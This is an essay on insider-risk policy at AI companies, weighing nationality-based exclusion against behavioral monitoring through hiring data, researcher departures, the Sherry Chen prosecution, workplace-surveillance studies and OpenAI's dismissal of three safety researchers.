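According to an article in Just Security, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The article also cites MacroPolo, a think tank that tracks AI talent, which found that people with undergraduate degrees from China made up 38 percent of researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2024 and similar conferences, up from 29 percent five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

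These figures overstate how many people a rule against all foreign persons would exclude, because the 70 percent includes naturalized citizens and green-card holders, who are not foreign persons under export law. The figures also describe researchers in general, not the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI. Even so, they suggest that such a rule would exclude many of the people these companies compete to hire.

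China is the main alternative employer for many Chinese researchers at AI companies, and its government recruits actively through programs such as Qiming. An experienced researcher who is pushed out still knows the company's training methods, so a rule excluding Chinese citizens could send to China some of the knowledge it was meant to protect. Supporters of exclusion could answer that companies should therefore stop hiring Chinese citizens for sensitive work, but that would only address the risk from future hires, not from people already employed.

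Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 stock-market filing that changes to immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep highly qualified people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). In 2023 it told the government that too few qualified people were available in the United States. Stock-market filings list almost every conceivable risk, and employers benefit from a larger pool of applicants, so these statements are weak evidence of how much restricting foreign staff would cost.

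In the same filing, Anthropic warned of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" in response to its positions on AI policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. It did not allege that this had happened. Foreign employees can be vulnerable to pressure from Washington as well as from their home governments, because an engineer on a work visa can lose the right to stay. The government approved 219 beneficiaries of H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, though the number currently on staff may differ.

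### Who has left, and why

After the June order, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's one relevant figure gives no sign of an exodus. The company reported about 1 percent "regrettable" attrition, which usually means departures an employer wanted to prevent, for the 12 months to September 30, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people*. But companies decide which departures count as regrettable, and the figure isn't broken down by nationality. Only three of those 12 months came after the order, when the coming stock-market listing gave employees a strong reason to stay.

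Yao Shunyu, who helped develop Claude 3.7 Sonnet, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 partly because of what he considered "anti-China" statements by Anthropic, according to VietTimes, a Vietnamese outlet relaying a South China Morning Post article. In September 2025 Anthropic had called China an adversarial nation while tightening limits on Chinese-owned customers. Yao wrote on his blog that such statements made up about 40 percent of his reasons for leaving, and that he could not discuss most of the others. Anthropic lost him, but he moved to another American-owned company. A different researcher with the same name left OpenAI for Tencent in China.

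In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on a podcast that OpenAI had more Chinese staff because Anthropic did not like to hire Chinese people. This was his own opinion, according to *前OpenAI研究员称Anthropic“不喜欢招中国人”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). VietTimes reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The VietTimes article also noted that several graduates of a university in Wuhan had joined Anthropic that year, which shows that the company has no complete ban, though it may still be reluctant to hire more. If DePue were right, Anthropic might be breaking the law on national-origin discrimination, but nobody can test his claim without hiring figures.

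There is more evidence about university scientists, some of whom the Justice Department investigated under the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond.

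For *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, a study with the Committee of 100, Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li (2021) asked scientists of all backgrounds about government surveillance. About 51 percent of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about it, compared with 12 percent of the others. This gap suggests that the fear was not just general unhappiness among scientists.

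Researchers at Stanford's SCCEI reported in 2024 that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities may account for part of the increase. AI companies pay far more than universities, so their employees may be slower to leave. The surveys are good evidence that scientists are afraid, but weaker evidence of how many engineers an AI company would lose.

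### The prosecution of Sherry Chen

Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service in Ohio, was born in China and became a US citizen in 1997. She built models to forecast floods on the Ohio River. In 2012, while visiting her parents in China, she met a former classmate who had become a vice minister of water resources. He asked how the United States paid for repairs to its reservoirs.

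Back in Ohio, Chen logged in to a restricted government database of dams with a password a colleague had given her, but found nothing that answered the official's question. She sent him links to public web pages and suggested he contact a specialist at another agency. The specialist reported the exchange to security officials.

In June 2013 two agents from the Commerce Department, which oversees the Weather Service, questioned Chen for about seven hours. When they asked about her last meeting with the official, she said it was in 2011, but it was in 2012. Federal agents arrested her at her office in October 2014. The charges included unlawful access to the database and false statements, and she faced up to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors dropped all the charges in March 2015, a week before her trial, without giving a reason.

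The Commerce Department still dismissed her in 2016, largely over the same events. In April 2018 a judge at the board that hears federal employees' appeals called her the victim of a "gross injustice" and ordered the department to reinstate her. The department appealed, but the board had too few members to decide the case. It ended in November 2022, eight years after the arrest, when the department agreed to pay her $550,000 at once and $1.25 million over ten years.

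A bar on foreign citizens would not have applied to Chen. Monitoring conduct could have flagged the borrowed password, and vetting foreign ties could have flagged her meeting with a senior Chinese official. Both events happened, but the investigators misread them. They could have checked whether her colleagues also shared passwords, and her emails showed what she had sent. An AI company's investigators could make the same mistakes about an engineer who has a classmate in a Chinese ministry.

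The agents who questioned her belonged to the department's internal security unit. In a 2021 report, a Senate committee accused the unit of opening broad, poorly supported investigations, many of them into employees of Chinese descent. The department then abolished the unit. A company that builds a similar team needs someone outside the team to check why it opens cases.

### Privacy, trust and slower research

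Monitoring behavior affects more people than screening by nationality, because it puts honest employees of every nationality under observation. Security software may record private matters, such as a visit to a doctor's website or a message to a recruiter. Prompts to an internal AI model can be more revealing, since people ask chatbots about their health, money and arguments with their managers. A company that logs every prompt to catch spies also collects material that a spy could use for blackmail. It can reduce this risk by keeping ordinary logs only briefly and requiring investigators to give a reason before opening them.

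*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people. It found that monitoring increased stress but found no evidence that it improved performance. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about monitoring and kept it less invasive. However, most research on workplace monitoring concerns employers who track how hard people work, and engineers may object less to a log that only records who opened the model weights.

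Monitoring may even encourage some misconduct. In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel and colleagues (2023) told half the participants in an experiment that they were under electronic surveillance, and that half cheated more on a task. The researchers argued that people who feel watched also feel less responsible for their behavior, and that fair treatment weakens the effect. Cheating on a small task is very different from stealing a model, but a company that relies on employees to report suspicious conduct has good reason to keep their trust.

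Access controls also slow research. If approvals, repeated logins and restricted computers take half an hour a day from each of 1,000 researchers who work eight hours, the company loses as much working time as if about 62 of them had left. Compartments can slow research more, because a researcher who cannot see a colleague's failed experiment may repeat it. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly for security, but has not said how much of the delay was due to security.

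A nationality rule burdens fewer people than behavioral screening does, but each of them may lose a job or a career. Companies may find those losses easier to ignore than every employee losing half an hour a day.

### Conduct rules and dissent

A rule against sharing confidential information applies both to a spy and to an employee who takes a safety concern outside the company. On October 9, 2026, the day federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan over the hidden recorder, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It did not accuse them of spying. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

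The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

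An outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, with whom, and what OpenAI had authorized to choose between these accounts. Even if OpenAI applied its policy correctly, other employees may now hesitate to raise concerns with evaluators. If it misapplied the policy, the policy gave it a way to remove critics without mentioning their criticism. Monitoring software cannot settle such a dispute, because sending a file to an evaluator can leave almost the same record as sending it to a competitor.

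OpenAI and its competitors could reduce the uncertainty by listing in writing what safety staff may share with each evaluator. They could also have someone outside the managers' chain of command review any dismissal that involves a safety concern. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. The law does not include outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients.
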